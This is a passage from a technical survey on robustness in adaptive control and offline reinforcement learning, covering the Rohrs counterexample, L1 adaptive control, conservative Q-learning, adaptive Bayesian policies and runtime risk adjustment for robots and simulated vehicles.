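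Leakage, also called sigma modification, constantly pulls each gain towards zero or another preset value. It doesn't require a known noise level, but it also pulls on gains that are correct. Once the disturbance ends, K_y halves about every nine seconds. This plant is stable without feedback, so the decay does little harm. A plant that needs feedback would start to diverge, and the controller would have to learn the gain again. A variant called e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so that it fades as the error does. Machine-learning engineers also use leakage, which they call weight decay. The survey *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that control engineers first derived many such changes to update rules to cope with unmodelled dynamics, and compares those dynamics to the unseen data a trained model encounters.

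Projection keeps the gains inside a set that the designer considers safe. If an update would cross the boundary, projection removes the part that points outwards, and it leaves updates that point back inside unchanged. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that projection keeps every signal bounded, whatever the command, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's. This is the strongest result for any of the six limits on this example, though a bounded error can still be large. The designer also has to choose the set without knowing the lag she left out. Her model suggests a gain of 1, so a cap of 5 allows plenty of adaptation and happens to stay well below 17, but a cap of 20 would have been useless because it is above 17.

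Normalisation shrinks updates when signals are large, which prevents one violent event from changing the gains too much. It hardly affects drift, because drift happens while signals are small. In the example it postpones the failure by only 16 seconds. Slow adaptation postpones the failure much longer but does not remove the cause, and it makes the controller slower to respond to a real change. Flight tests by Xargay and colleagues confirm that the adaptation rate matters. At the original rates, the parameters drifted slowly throughout the run, and at rates 1.5 times as high they ran away after 110 seconds.

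A switching controller chooses among designs that engineers have tested beforehand. A typical rule compares how well each design's model has predicted recent data, and switches only when another model has done better by a set margin for a minimum time. The gain can never drift to an untested value, but the controller may have no good option if conditions change in a way nobody foresaw. Thompson and Welsh proposed a simple form of switching after the X-15 flights, with several fixed gains to choose from.

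### The price of stability

All the repairs that stop the drift leave some error. Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, calculated this trade-off for a form of leakage that grows with the signal. It subtracts γ × ν × r² × K_r from the update of K_r, and γ × ν × y² × K_y from the update of K_y. When adaptation is very fast, the control signal becomes

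u = (2 ÷ ν) × (y_m − y)

which is a fixed controller with a feedback gain of 2 ÷ ν. The table applies this to Rohrs's plant. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can take before it becomes unstable.

| ν | Equivalent fixed gain | Phase margin | Final output, as a share of a constant command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.117 | 17.1 | 0° | 97% |
| 0.426 | 4.7 | 45° | 90% |
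| 1 | 2.0 | about 78° | 80% |

The smallest ν that works corresponds to a limit of about 17, the same as for a fixed controller. Nguyen notes that older forms of leakage can also stabilise this plant, but engineers must find suitable values by trial and error.

### L1 adaptive control in flight

L1 adaptive control tries to keep fast learning without its dangers. The controller updates its estimate very quickly but passes the resulting control signal through a low-pass filter, which removes fast changes before they reach the plant. The estimate can therefore jump around while the agent's actions change smoothly. Hovakimyan and colleagues show for a simple plant that the controller's prediction error is at most

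2 × (largest possible value of the unknown parameter) ÷ √(adaptation rate)

so raising the adaptation rate 100-fold cuts this bound to a tenth. The filter determines how much lag the loop can tolerate.

Xargay and colleagues tested an L1 controller with an adaptation rate of 30,000 and a filter that passed only changes slower than about 0.6 radians per second. In flight, with the artificial lag and a command that oscillated at 1.6 radians per second, the MRAC parameters drifted. MRAC with e-modification stayed stable but could not follow even the constant part of the command. The L1 controller stayed stable and followed the constant part but not the oscillation, which its filter blocked. In another flight, the researchers let MRAC become unstable and then engaged the L1 controller, which steadied the aircraft in about 1.5 seconds.

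They also simulated a failure in which the left aileron, a control surface on the wing, jammed at 6 degrees and later came free.

| Controller | Recovery after the aileron jammed | Recovery after it came free |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot alone, with fixed settings | About 20 seconds | No figure given |
| Autopilot with MRAC | About 20 seconds | Became unstable |
| Autopilot with MRAC and e-modification | About 35 seconds | About 50 seconds |
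| Autopilot with L1 | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |

The L1 controller did best, but its advantage over the autopilot alone was only five seconds in one simulated failure. Earlier flight tests had suggested a larger benefit because the aircraft became unstable without L1, but the researchers had deliberately detuned the autopilot in those tests to show what L1 could do.

The journal version, *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues, 2011), concludes that L1 control solves the problem that Rohrs and colleagues posed. The team included developers of the method and Valavani, who co-wrote the original counterexample. The tests show that the L1 controller can handle this lag where plain MRAC cannot, but they are weaker evidence that its success came from adaptation.

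### Is L1 control adaptive?

*Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control* (2014) argues that the controller's output is the same as that of a fixed proportional-integral (PI) controller with an added perturbation. A PI controller reacts to the current deviation and to the sum of past deviations. For the simplest case, with a command of zero, a few lines of algebra show where the adaptation goes. Let x be the plant's state, x̂ the controller's prediction of it, θ̂ the estimated parameter, and a, b and k fixed constants:

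- Predictor: dx̂/dt = −a × x̂ + b × (u + θ̂ × x)
- Filter: du/dt = −k × (u + θ̂ × x)

The predictor equation implies that u + θ̂ × x equals (dx̂/dt + a × x̂) ÷ b. Putting this into the filter equation and integrating gives

u = −(k ÷ b) × (x̂ + a × the integral of x̂) + a constant

The estimate θ̂ no longer appears. Fast adaptation keeps x̂ close to x, so the controller behaves almost like a PI controller with fixed gains. Ortega and Panteley, in *L1–"Adaptive" Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control*, add that if this PI controller does not stabilise a plant, the L1 controller will not either. *L1-Adaptive Control* finds that for a simple plant the filter worsens performance and robustness compared with standard MRAC. *What is L1 adaptive control* calls the comparisons that favour L1 misleading and notes that engineers had used filters in adaptive control before L1.

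*Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018), which applies L1 control to small power networks, defends the method by arguing that standard MRAC also approximates a PI controller. It adds that the equivalence holds only while the estimates stay within their projection bounds and the actuators stay below their limits. Some L1 designs, such as those for plants whose response to the control signal is unknown, remain nonlinear. The paper also argues that a comparison in which another form of MRAC clearly outperformed L1 used an example that did not need fast adaptation.

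The algebra is hard to dispute for the simple designs it covers. For those designs, the flight results support a well-chosen fixed controller at least as much as they support adaptation. Nguyen's calculation supports the same conclusion, since his adaptive controller also approaches a fixed one as adaptation gets faster. A direct test would have flown a PI controller with the equivalent gains on the same aircraft. The practical question is whether designers find good fixed gains more easily through the L1 method than by tuning a PI controller directly.

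### How much modelling error an adaptive controller can tolerate

Later theory has replaced the assumption of a perfectly known structure with explicit tolerances. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) proves that, for one kind of adaptive controller, the influence of each past disturbance fades at least geometrically:

size of the signals ≤ c × λⁿ × (starting size) + c × (the sum of past commands, disturbances and modelling errors, each multiplied by λ once for every step since it occurred)

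Here n is the number of steps taken and λ is below 1. In Rohrs's example, by contrast, a small disturbance could have an unlimited effect if it lasted long enough. The bound makes it possible to prove that the controller tolerates some unmodelled dynamics.

*Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (2025) develops deadzone-adapted disturbance suppression (DADS), a current form of the dead zone. It proves robustness only for systems in which the unmodelled dynamics act through the same channel as the control signal, and leaves open how far such guarantees extend.

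*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) allows a modelling error at each step of up to

δ × (1 + size of recent outputs + size of recent control signals)

and proves stability as long as δ stays below a threshold. The result also bears on controllers that use a neural network as their model of the plant. A larger network can fit the plant more closely, which reduces the modelling error. But it can also react more sharply to small changes in its inputs, which lowers the threshold. A more accurate model can therefore leave the controller with less room for error, and nobody has yet worked out how the threshold depends on the network's design.

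## Cautious and adaptive policies learned from fixed data

The adaptive controllers that Rohrs and his colleagues studied learned while they ran. In offline reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, such as treatment records or a robot's logs, and cannot try anything out before deployment. This suits tasks in which experiments are slow or dangerous. But the records never cover everything, so the designers have to decide how the agent should treat actions on which it has little data. A conservative policy avoids such actions, and the designers set in advance how strongly it does so. An adaptive policy may try them after deployment and adjust its behavior based on the results.

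### Why untested actions look too good

Many of these agents learn a value, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation, or state, s. It is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The agent learns by repeatedly moving each value towards a target:

target = reward received + γ × (highest Q among the actions available in the next state)

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

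Taking the highest estimated value leads to overestimates when the estimates are uncertain. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates typically err by 1 in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average. The agent chooses the action with the largest positive error, and the training target carries that error into the value of the previous state. If this happens at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the errors can add up to about 150.

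An agent that could experiment would try the overrated action, get a disappointing reward and correct its estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline agent cannot do this. Their scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert's. On data from a mediocre policy for a simulated hopping robot, a standard algorithm designed for agents that can experiment scored 0.8, while simply imitating the data scored 29.0.

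### Conservative Q-learning

Their remedy, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty during training. The agent looks for values that minimise the average over the data of

α × (soft maximum of Q over all actions − Q of the recorded action) + ½ × (Q of the recorded action − target)²

The soft maximum, ln Σ exp(Q), is a smooth approximation of the highest value. The penalty lowers the values of whichever actions look best and raises those of the recorded actions, so an action keeps a high value only if the data support it. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the agent is very unlikely to overestimate the value of its own policy. The more data the agent has, the smaller α can be.

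They also prove that a closely related version of CQL amounts to maximising

estimated return − α × (distance from the policy that produced the data)

For a single choice, the distance is the sum over actions of π × (π ÷ π_β − 1), where π is the probability that the agent takes the action and π_β is the probability that the recorded policy took it. Suppose the recorded policy chose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and the average reward in the data is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. The agent will then choose B with probability 0.1 + 0.0225 ÷ α, up to 100%.

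| Weight α | How often the agent chooses B |
|---|---|
| 0.025 or less | 100% |
| 0.05 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 12% |

With a small weight the agent takes the better action, and with a large one it nearly copies the data, although B pays twice as much. If the recorded policy had never chosen B, the distance would be infinite and the agent would never try it, whatever the weight. (A neural network guesses the values of unrecorded actions from similar recorded ones, so in practice the ban is less absolute.)

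CQL scored 58.0 on the hopping robot, twice the score of imitation. For some tasks the algorithm tunes the weight α during training, but α has no role after training, and the agent keeps the caution it has learned. The weight also combines a risk estimate (how unreliable the data are) with a risk attitude (how much the owner minds risk), which a designer might want to keep separate.

### How much the weight matters

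Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robot arms to move objects and take them out of a drawer, using weights from 0 to 50, in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. At 0 the values grew without limit, and 0.01 was still too low to prevent serious overestimation. Weights from 0.1 to 2 worked reasonably well. At 10 the results were generally poor, and at 50 the robot did little more than imitate its data.

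The workable range is wide, but designers cannot search for it by running the robot, since offline learning is meant to avoid that. The paper suggests watching the training logs. It recommends raising α if unrecorded actions still have values about as high as recorded ones, even with a more flexible network. It recommends lowering α if the average value of the recorded actions first rises and then falls, and a smaller α gives the same pattern.

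*Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) reports the same failure with α near zero. The agent overvalued loan prices missing from the lender's records and never learned an effective policy. Performance improved greatly as α rose. In *Unified Off-Policy Learning to Rank* (2023), however, which trains agents to order lists of documents, α made little difference unless it was large enough to tie the agent to the old ranking.

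### Uncertainty as a hidden part of the task

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, argue that tuning the degree of caution cannot solve the problem. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. The data are consistent with several possible environments, which agree about the recorded actions and differ elsewhere.
2. The agent can give each environment a probability, based on its prior beliefs and on how well the environment fits the data.
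3. After deployment the agent acts in one of these environments, but nobody tells it which one. A reasonable goal is the highest average return across all of them, weighted by probability.
4. That makes the task equivalent to one with a hidden part. The agent may see its surroundings perfectly, but it cannot see which environment it is in. The technical name for such a task is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.
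5. Every reward and every new state is a clue to the hidden part. In general, the best policy therefore depends on what the agent has seen since deployment as well as on its current state.

The agent does not have to remember everything. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the current state and the current probability of each environment are enough. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities:

new probability of an environment ∝ old probability × probability of the latest observation in that environment

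They prove with a simple example that an adaptive agent can need far fewer steps than one without memory. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor, n steps from either end. One end is an exit, but the data don't show which. An adaptive agent walks to one end and, if it finds no exit, walks back to the other. That takes n or 3n steps, so 2n on average. An agent without memory has to follow the same rule every time it stands in the same place. If it always turns right, it never gets out when the exit is on the left, so it has to choose its direction partly at random. It then needs at least n²/2 steps on average. For n = 100, the adaptive agent averages 200 steps and the agent without memory at least 5,000. Extra caution doesn't help, because the data give no reason to think either direction is riskier.

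### Weighing several value functions

Keeping a probability for every possible environment is impractical in complex tasks. Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, APE-V, instead keeps several value functions, each representing one guess about the environment. Each has a weight, and all weights start equal. After every step, the agent checks how well each function predicted what happened:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−(prediction error)²)

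The prediction error is the gap between a function's value before the step and the reward plus its discounted value afterwards. If two functions start at 50% each and have errors of 0 and 1, their weights become 73% and 27%. The policy is trained to pick the action with the highest weighted average value. During training, the algorithm draws weights at random so that the policy learns what to do under any of them. After deployment, the value functions and the policy stay fixed and only the weights change. The weights return to equal at the start of each new attempt.

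In one experiment, the agent had to leave a room with four doors. A photograph of an aeroplane, a car, a ship or a truck indicated which door was unlocked. If an agent without memory misclassified the photograph, it kept trying the same locked door until time ran out, whereas APE-V tried another. APE-V could often get out even when only one of its five value functions had classified the photograph correctly. A conservative agent, which penalised disagreement among its value functions, did worse than an agent with a single value function. It tended to get stuck before reaching any door because its value functions disagreed about the useful moves.

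The researchers also tested the agents on new mazes. After training on 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31% of the new ones and a conservative agent solved 23%. After training on 1,000, APE-V solved 79% and the conservative agent solved 75%. Results varied by about four percentage points between training runs, so only the gain with 200 mazes is convincing. It makes sense that adaptation helped more there, since an agent trained on fewer mazes has more left to learn.

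Ghosh and colleagues call APE-V's improvement on standard simulated-robot tasks "relatively minor". They think these datasets leave few very different possibilities to choose between. On the three datasets that included expert behaviour, APE-V scored one to six points below its conservative counterpart.

### A caution level that can change after training

An agent can also adapt by changing how cautious it is. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train one value function for all levels of caution and choose the level during operation. Their Q(s, a, δ) is the highest number that the true value reaches or exceeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A smaller δ gives a lower, more cautious value. In the simplest version, the agent subtracts from each target

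α × √(ln(1/δ) ÷ number of times the data contain that action in that state)

Suppose α = 1 and an agent makes a single choice between two actions. The familiar action appears 2,500 times in the data and has an average reward of 0.5, while the rare one appears 25 times and averages 0.8. At δ = 0.01, the familiar action scores 0.46 and the rare one 0.37, so the agent chooses the familiar one. With the same data and training but δ = 0.5, the scores are 0.48 and 0.63, so it chooses the rare one.

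After deployment, the agent is supposed to favour the level of δ whose values best predict what it observes. (The printed formula favours the levels that predict worst, probably because it lacks a minus sign.) Agents that adjust a CVaR level during operation do something similar, but a CVaR level expresses how much bad outcomes should count, whereas δ concerns doubt about an estimate.

Hong and colleagues tested the idea under a small change in conditions. An agent had to cross a grid containing lava, and in the training data its moves went astray 30% of the time. After training, the researchers cut that rate to 15%, which made shorter paths past the lava worthwhile. CQL agents with a weight of 0.2 or more remained too cautious, while the adaptive agent reduced its caution over ten attempts and found the better route. However, this change made the grid safer. If slipping had become more common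 instead, the agent would have had to learn about it by falling into the lava.

They also tested the method on 17 Atari games, using a scale where 0 matches random play and 100 matches a well-known game-playing algorithm.

| Training data | CQL | Hong and colleagues' method, δ fixed | Hong and colleagues' method, δ adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of a learning agent's experience | 56.9 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
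| Random 5% | 105.7 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
| First 10%, when the agent still played badly | 65.8 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

The margins of error overlap in the first two rows. The gain is clear in the last row, where the data come from a poor player and are least useful to imitate. But a method with no conservative penalty scored 73.8 on the same data, so much of the gain may come from being less cautious rather than from adjusting the level of caution.

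### Recent work without a penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, drop the penalty. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment on the same data. The agent then practises in simulated runs, each using a single model from start to finish, so that a policy with memory can learn to infer which model it is facing.

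Without a penalty, overestimation returns. NEUBAY limits it by making the imagined runs long. For a run of H steps, the target is

the discounted sum of the H imagined rewards + γᴴ × (Q at the end of the run)

The Q-value at the end of a run is overestimated. If γ is 0.99, it is discounted to 95% of its size after five steps and to 8% after 256. But model errors accumulate over long runs, so the algorithm ends a run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data.

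NEUBAY set new records on seven of 33 datasets, but its average score was lower than the best conservative method's in every group of tasks. In the main group, which used simulated walking and running robots, NEUBAY averaged 80.1 and the best conservative method averaged 83.6. NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of 11 low-quality datasets and five of seven with medium quality and moderate variety, but only three of 15 that covered a narrow range of behaviour.

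The researchers then put a penalty for uncertain actions back in:

| Penalty weight | Average on 12 D4RL movement tasks | Average on nine NeoRL movement tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

These averages favour little or no penalty, but the penalty's effect varied widely. On one dataset for the hopping robot, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best weight differed between datasets, so the designer again has to guess it.

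Removing NEUBAY's memory lowered its D4RL average from 80.1 to 75.8 but raised its NeoRL average from 64.7 to 66.8. Some of its success therefore comes from planning without a penalty rather than from adapting after deployment.

The algorithm is also sensitive to some of its fixed settings. When the researchers ended imagined runs at the level of disagreement that 10% of the recorded data exceed, instead of at the maximum, the D4RL average fell sharply to 22.5. They chose two other settings for each dataset by testing agents in the real environment. This is common practice and benefits rival methods too, but it isn't possible for a designer who cannot experiment before deployment.

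Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if an agent will keep learning after deployment, offline training should preserve its ability to improve, which requires memory, exploration, and the ability to correct its mistakes. Too much caution can make useful actions so unlikely that the agent never rediscovers them.

They still accept that moderate caution may be necessary and that designers can adjust it after training. They also call overestimation a major unsolved problem, and the earlier NEUBAY paper recommends bringing penalties back where safety is critical. Few benchmarks measure whether an offline agent improves after deployment, and even fewer change the conditions after training. Most published scores are therefore weak evidence of how agents handle regime changes.

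### When one trial is worth its cost

A small example shows what the choice between caution and adaptation depends on. A known action pays 0.5 a round. An untried action either pays 1 every round, with probability 0.3, or pays 0 every round. An agent without memory should stick to the known action, since the untried one is worth only 0.3 a round on average. An agent with memory can try it once, keep it if it pays, and otherwise go back. Over N rounds, its average total is

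0.3 × N + 0.7 × 0.5 × (N − 1) = 0.65N − 0.35

The known action earns 0.5N, so the trial is worthwhile when there are three or more rounds. The table also includes two variations. In the first, the bad case also brings a one-time loss of 20. In the second, a failed trial ends the task and the agent earns nothing more.

| Rounds | Never try | Try once | Try once, failure costs 20 | Try once, failure ends the task |
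|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 | −13.05 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.60 | −12.40 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.15 | −7.85 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 64.65 | 50.65 | 30.0 |

A long horizon can make up for a mistake with a large penalty. If failure means a loss of 20, the trial comes out ahead on average when the horizon is at least 96 rounds. But no horizon is long enough to make up for a mistake that ends the task, because a longer future also increases what the agent could lose. Mistakes in Ghosh and colleagues' door and maze experiments are minor, since a wrong turn wastes only a few steps. A lending system that raises its borrowing limit to see what happens risks a mistake closer to the kind that ends the task, because it cannot recover money that a thief has already borrowed.

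Averages also leave out the owner's attitude to risk, so the Bayesian argument assumes an owner who cares only about the average. With 100 rounds and a cost of 20, the agent that tries has a 70% chance of ending with 29.5 and a 30% chance of ending with 100. Many owners would prefer a certain 50 to that gamble, even though the gamble's average is slightly higher.

The result also depends on the 30% estimate, which the data cannot confirm because they contain nothing about the untried action. Over ten rounds, a trial with no penalty for failure is worthwhile if the chance of the good case is above 9%, so a rough estimate is enough. If failure carries a penalty of 20, the chance has to be above 80%, and the agent needs much stronger grounds for its estimate.

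### Environments the agent did not consider

The Bayesian argument assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers. Updating only shifts probability among these candidates. If all of them are wrong, the agent may become confident in whichever is least wrong.

Suppose the agent considers only the two original cases, in which the untried action always pays 1 or always pays 0. In reality, each trial of that action has a 90% chance of paying 1 and a 10% chance of losing 20. If the first trial succeeds, the agent becomes certain that it is in the good case, although one success, or even several, is weak evidence against a rare disaster. Even if it returns to the known action after the first loss, its average total over ten rounds is −5.4, compared with 5 if it never tries the new action.

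Using more value functions or models helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes. APE-V's success with the locked doors depended on at least one of its value functions being right about the photograph. NEUBAY's 100 models all learn from the same data, so they can make the same errors and give similar predictions where they should differ.

The argument also assumes that the environment does not change again. In Ghosh and colleagues' formal version, the hidden environment stays the same throughout an attempt, so old evidence counts as much as new. Suppose an action succeeds 80% of the time in good conditions and 20% of the time in bad ones, and the agent starts with even odds. Each success multiplies the odds of good conditions by four, and each failure divides them by four. After 100 rounds of good conditions, the agent has seen about 60 more successes than failures. If conditions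 then turn bad, it needs about another 100 rounds to return to even odds, and it would need more if the good conditions had lasted longer.

Designers can fix this by having the agent assume that conditions might change at any time. If it assumes a 1% chance of a change each round, its confidence stops growing early on, and it returns to even odds within about six rounds of the change. But the designers have to choose the 1% in advance, which involves the same trade-off as choosing the length of an estimation window. Ni and colleagues' position paper lists guarantees under changing conditions among the open theoretical questions.

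A conservative policy has a similar weakness. CQL's guarantee against overestimation applies to the environment that produced the data, and it penalizes actions that are rare in those data. After a regime change, an action that is common in the data may be the dangerous one. A conservative agent trained on exchange rates from 2012 to 2014 would have learned that holding euros against francs was safe, because its data contained many examples of that position and no large losses.

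## Agents that change their level of caution while running

Conservative agents trained on fixed data keep the caution they learned, even if the danger has moved. Other agents keep their learned predictions but adjust an explicit risk level while they operate. An agent steering a boat, for example, can become more cautious near rocks and less cautious in open water. In simulated navigation, rules that adjust the level have seldom outperformed a well-chosen fixed level. The theory behind these rules covers average performance over a long run in much more depth than the first losses after a change.

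### Acting on the worst fraction of predicted outcomes

A distributional agent predicts the whole range of total rewards that might follow each action, whereas an ordinary value-learning agent stores only the expected average. To choose cautiously, the distributional agent averages only the worst fraction α of those predictions, which is CVaR applied to rewards instead of losses. At α = 1 it averages all of them and gives bad outcomes no extra weight. Lowering α makes the agent more cautious.

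Suppose an agent steering a boat can go between some rocks or around them. It predicts that the short route between the rocks earns 10 nine times out of ten and −30 otherwise, while the long route always earns 5.

| Fraction α | Value of the short route | Value of the long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | Short |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | Long |
| 0.1 | −30 | 5 | Long |

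*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can change their level of caution while running. These agents use an implicit quantile network (IQN), which can predict any quantile of the outcome distribution. The agent uses the risk setting α only when it averages these predictions, so an operator or a program can change α between steps without retraining the network.

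In the trading program's terms, α is a risk attitude and the predicted outcomes are a risk estimate. Changing α does not change the estimate. If a new current makes the long route dangerous, the agent will still predict a safe 5 there, and lowering α will send the boat into the current.

### Rules for setting the level

One rule, from earlier work on tiny drones, sets the risk parameter α based on the spread of bad outcomes in the agent's own predictions, smoothed over time with an exponentially weighted average. Another rule makes the agent more cautious as it gets closer to the nearest obstacle.

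The spread rule can count the same danger twice, because the average over the bad outcomes already falls as the spread grows. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, an agent with α = 0.75 subtracts 0.42 standard deviations from the mean, and one with α = 0.25 subtracts 1.27. If the predicted spread doubles and the rule also lowers α from 0.75 to 0.25, the deduction becomes six times as large. The distance rule avoids this problem but responds only to hazards that the sensors can detect.

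*TravSUITE* (2026), a system that helps ground vehicles judge terrain, predicts a range of possible costs for each cell of a map and uses CVaR to turn each range into one number. It adjusts its caution according to the vehicle's speed:

- Above an upper speed, caution rises by a small fixed step.
- Below a lower speed, caution falls by the same step.
- Between the two speeds, caution stays the same.

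The step size limits each update. The rule makes a fast vehicle careful and lets one that is making little progress try rougher ground. But a vehicle may be slow because the ground ahead is dangerous. The longer it stays slow, the more risk the rule allows, and the published formula sets no minimum level of caution.

### Results from simulated boats and drones

Zhang, Chang and colleagues compared fixed levels with the spread and distance rules in two simulators. In one, a boat had to reach a goal among obstacles and whirlpools that it could not sense directly. In the other, a drone with four simple range sensors had to cross a cluttered room. The table gives the percentage of successful trips with a standard IQN. For the drone, the paper reports only the best fixed level.

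| Risk level | Boat, easy | Boat, hard | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, α = 0.25 | 30.7% | 17.3% | – |
| Fixed, α = 0.5 | 54.7% | 43.3% | 70.2% |
| Fixed, α = 0.75 | 92.0% | 67.3% | – |
| Fixed, α = 1 | 92.7% | 73.3% | – |
| Set by distance to obstacles | 92.7% | 74.0% | 63.3% |
| Set by spread of bad outcomes | 89.3% | 65.3% | 68.7% |

On the hard boat task, the distance rule succeeded on one more trip out of 150 than the fixed level α = 1. The comparison slightly favors the fixed levels, because an operator would not have known in advance that 1 was best for the boat and 0.5 for the drone.

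Very cautious boats did worst, and most of their failures counted as collisions, a category that included leaving the area. On the easy task, the few successful trips at α = 0.25 averaged 83 seconds, compared with 35 at α = 1. A likely reason is that the agent had trained only with α = 1, so cautious choices took it into situations it had seldom practised, where its predictions were less reliable.

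Zhang, Chang and colleagues propose a different training method, in which the agent practises with many weightings of good and bad outcomes. This alone raised success on the hard boat task from 73.3% to 82.7% at α = 1. After training, their agent judges each action by the least favourable weighting within a set distance of equal weights, which raised success further, to 86.7%. The same network achieved 80.0% with the distance rule and 72.0% with the spread rule.

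The researchers chose the permitted distance, ρ, on separate test layouts and then left it fixed. When ρ is small, the agent's calculation comes to roughly

value of an action = average outcome − √(2ρ) × standard deviation of the outcomes

For the boat, ρ was 0.005, so the agent deducted only a tenth of a standard deviation. If outcomes are roughly normal, that is about as cautious as setting α = 0.95. The best result on this task therefore came from better training and a small, fixed amount of caution.

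With the newly trained network, the drone had fewer collisions under the distance rule than at the best fixed level of caution (5.2% against 7.5%), but it also completed fewer trips successfully (75.7% against 84.0%) because more flights ran out of time. All these results come from simulations, and the environment's behaviour did not change partway through a trip in any of the tests.

### Tightening fast and loosening slowly

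Walking robots do face abrupt changes, such as a step from dry ground onto ice. Zhang, Shu and Mo (2026), in *SafeMind*, describe a controller for four-legged robots that adjusts its caution as the terrain changes. It works as a safety filter. Another controller proposes a movement, and the filter picks the nearest movement that satisfies

expected rate of change of h + a × h − κ × σ ≥ 0

Here h is the safety margin, which is zero at the edge of danger, and a is a positive number that sets how fast the robot may approach that edge. The uncertainty about how the margin will change is σ, and κ is the level of caution. Suppose the margin is 10 cm, a is 2 per second and σ is 5 cm per second. With κ = 1 the robot may approach the edge at up to 15 cm per second, and with κ = 3 at up to 5 cm per second.

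The controller raises κ on difficult terrain, such as slippery patches or soft soil, and favours performance over caution on ordinary ground. It keeps κ between a minimum and a maximum, smooths its changes, and updates it less often than the robot's movements, which are updated 200 times a second. These limits prevent the filter itself from making the robot unstable. If no movement satisfies the condition, the filter relaxes the condition as a last resort.

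A designer could also let caution rise faster than it drops. That makes sense when too little caution can make the robot fall and too much only wastes time, but it means each false alarm slows the robot for longer. Suppose normal caution is 1, an alarm calls for 3, and the controller closes half the gap in one step. A one-step false alarm then raises caution to 2. If caution drops by half the remaining excess at each step, it is nearly back to normal after five steps. If it drops by 5% of the excess at each step, half the excess remains after about 14. With a false alarm every 20 steps, average caution is 1.1 at the faster rate and 1.8 at the slower one, so anyone able to trigger alarms could keep the slower-recovering robot slow.

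The exponentially weighted volatility estimate also rises quickly and falls slowly, so positions sized by it stay small for weeks after a jump like the Swiss franc's.

Zhang, Shu and Mo tested their controller, SafeMind, on 12 types of terrain, using simulations and two real robot models. They report three to ten times fewer safety violations than with rival controllers, and 10–15% lower energy use. These figures compare complete systems, and SafeMind also models uncertainty and can follow instructions such as avoiding wet surfaces, so it is unclear how much adjusting κ contributed to the gains.

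### A safety shield under frequent switching

An agent that keeps learning can adjust its behaviour as well as its caution, but perhaps too slowly. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes comparing the change an agent is about to face with the changes it has recovered from before:

ratio = forecast change in conditions ÷ largest change from which the agent reliably recovers

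One neural network summarises recent driving as a point in an abstract space, and another forecasts where that point will move. The distance between the two positions is the forecast change. When the ratio exceeds 1, the system can either reduce the reward for risky actions, which gradually changes what the agent learns, or tighten a safety shield, a program that checks each action just before the agent carries it out. If the predicted risk of a collision or near miss is too high, the shield substitutes the safest available action.

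Tomashevskiy tested both on a simulated car merging onto a motorway. Traffic density, speed and aggressiveness switched at random, with a 50% chance of a switch at every step. Each version of the agent trained for 20,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. The table shows the percentage of steps with a safety violation, with 95% confidence intervals. "Early" covers the first 1,000 steps after each switch and "tail" covers steps 3,000 to 5,000. "Peak" is the worst average over any 1,000 steps.

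| Version | Early | Peak | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with no safety mechanism | 6.9 ± 0.7 | 8.4 ± 0.4 | 7.0 ± 0.5 |
| Adjusted rewards only | 5.6 ± 2.2 | 4.2 ± 2.7 | 6.0 ± 0.5 |
| Shield only | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 3.4 ± 1.7 | 3.1 ± 0.6 |
| Both | 4.4 ± 1.0 | 5.4 ± 1.0 | 4.0 ± 0.3 |

The shield alone had the lowest peak and tail rates, and the combination had the lowest early rate. Only the shield's advantage in the tail is reasonably clear, because the leading versions' confidence intervals overlap in the other two columns.

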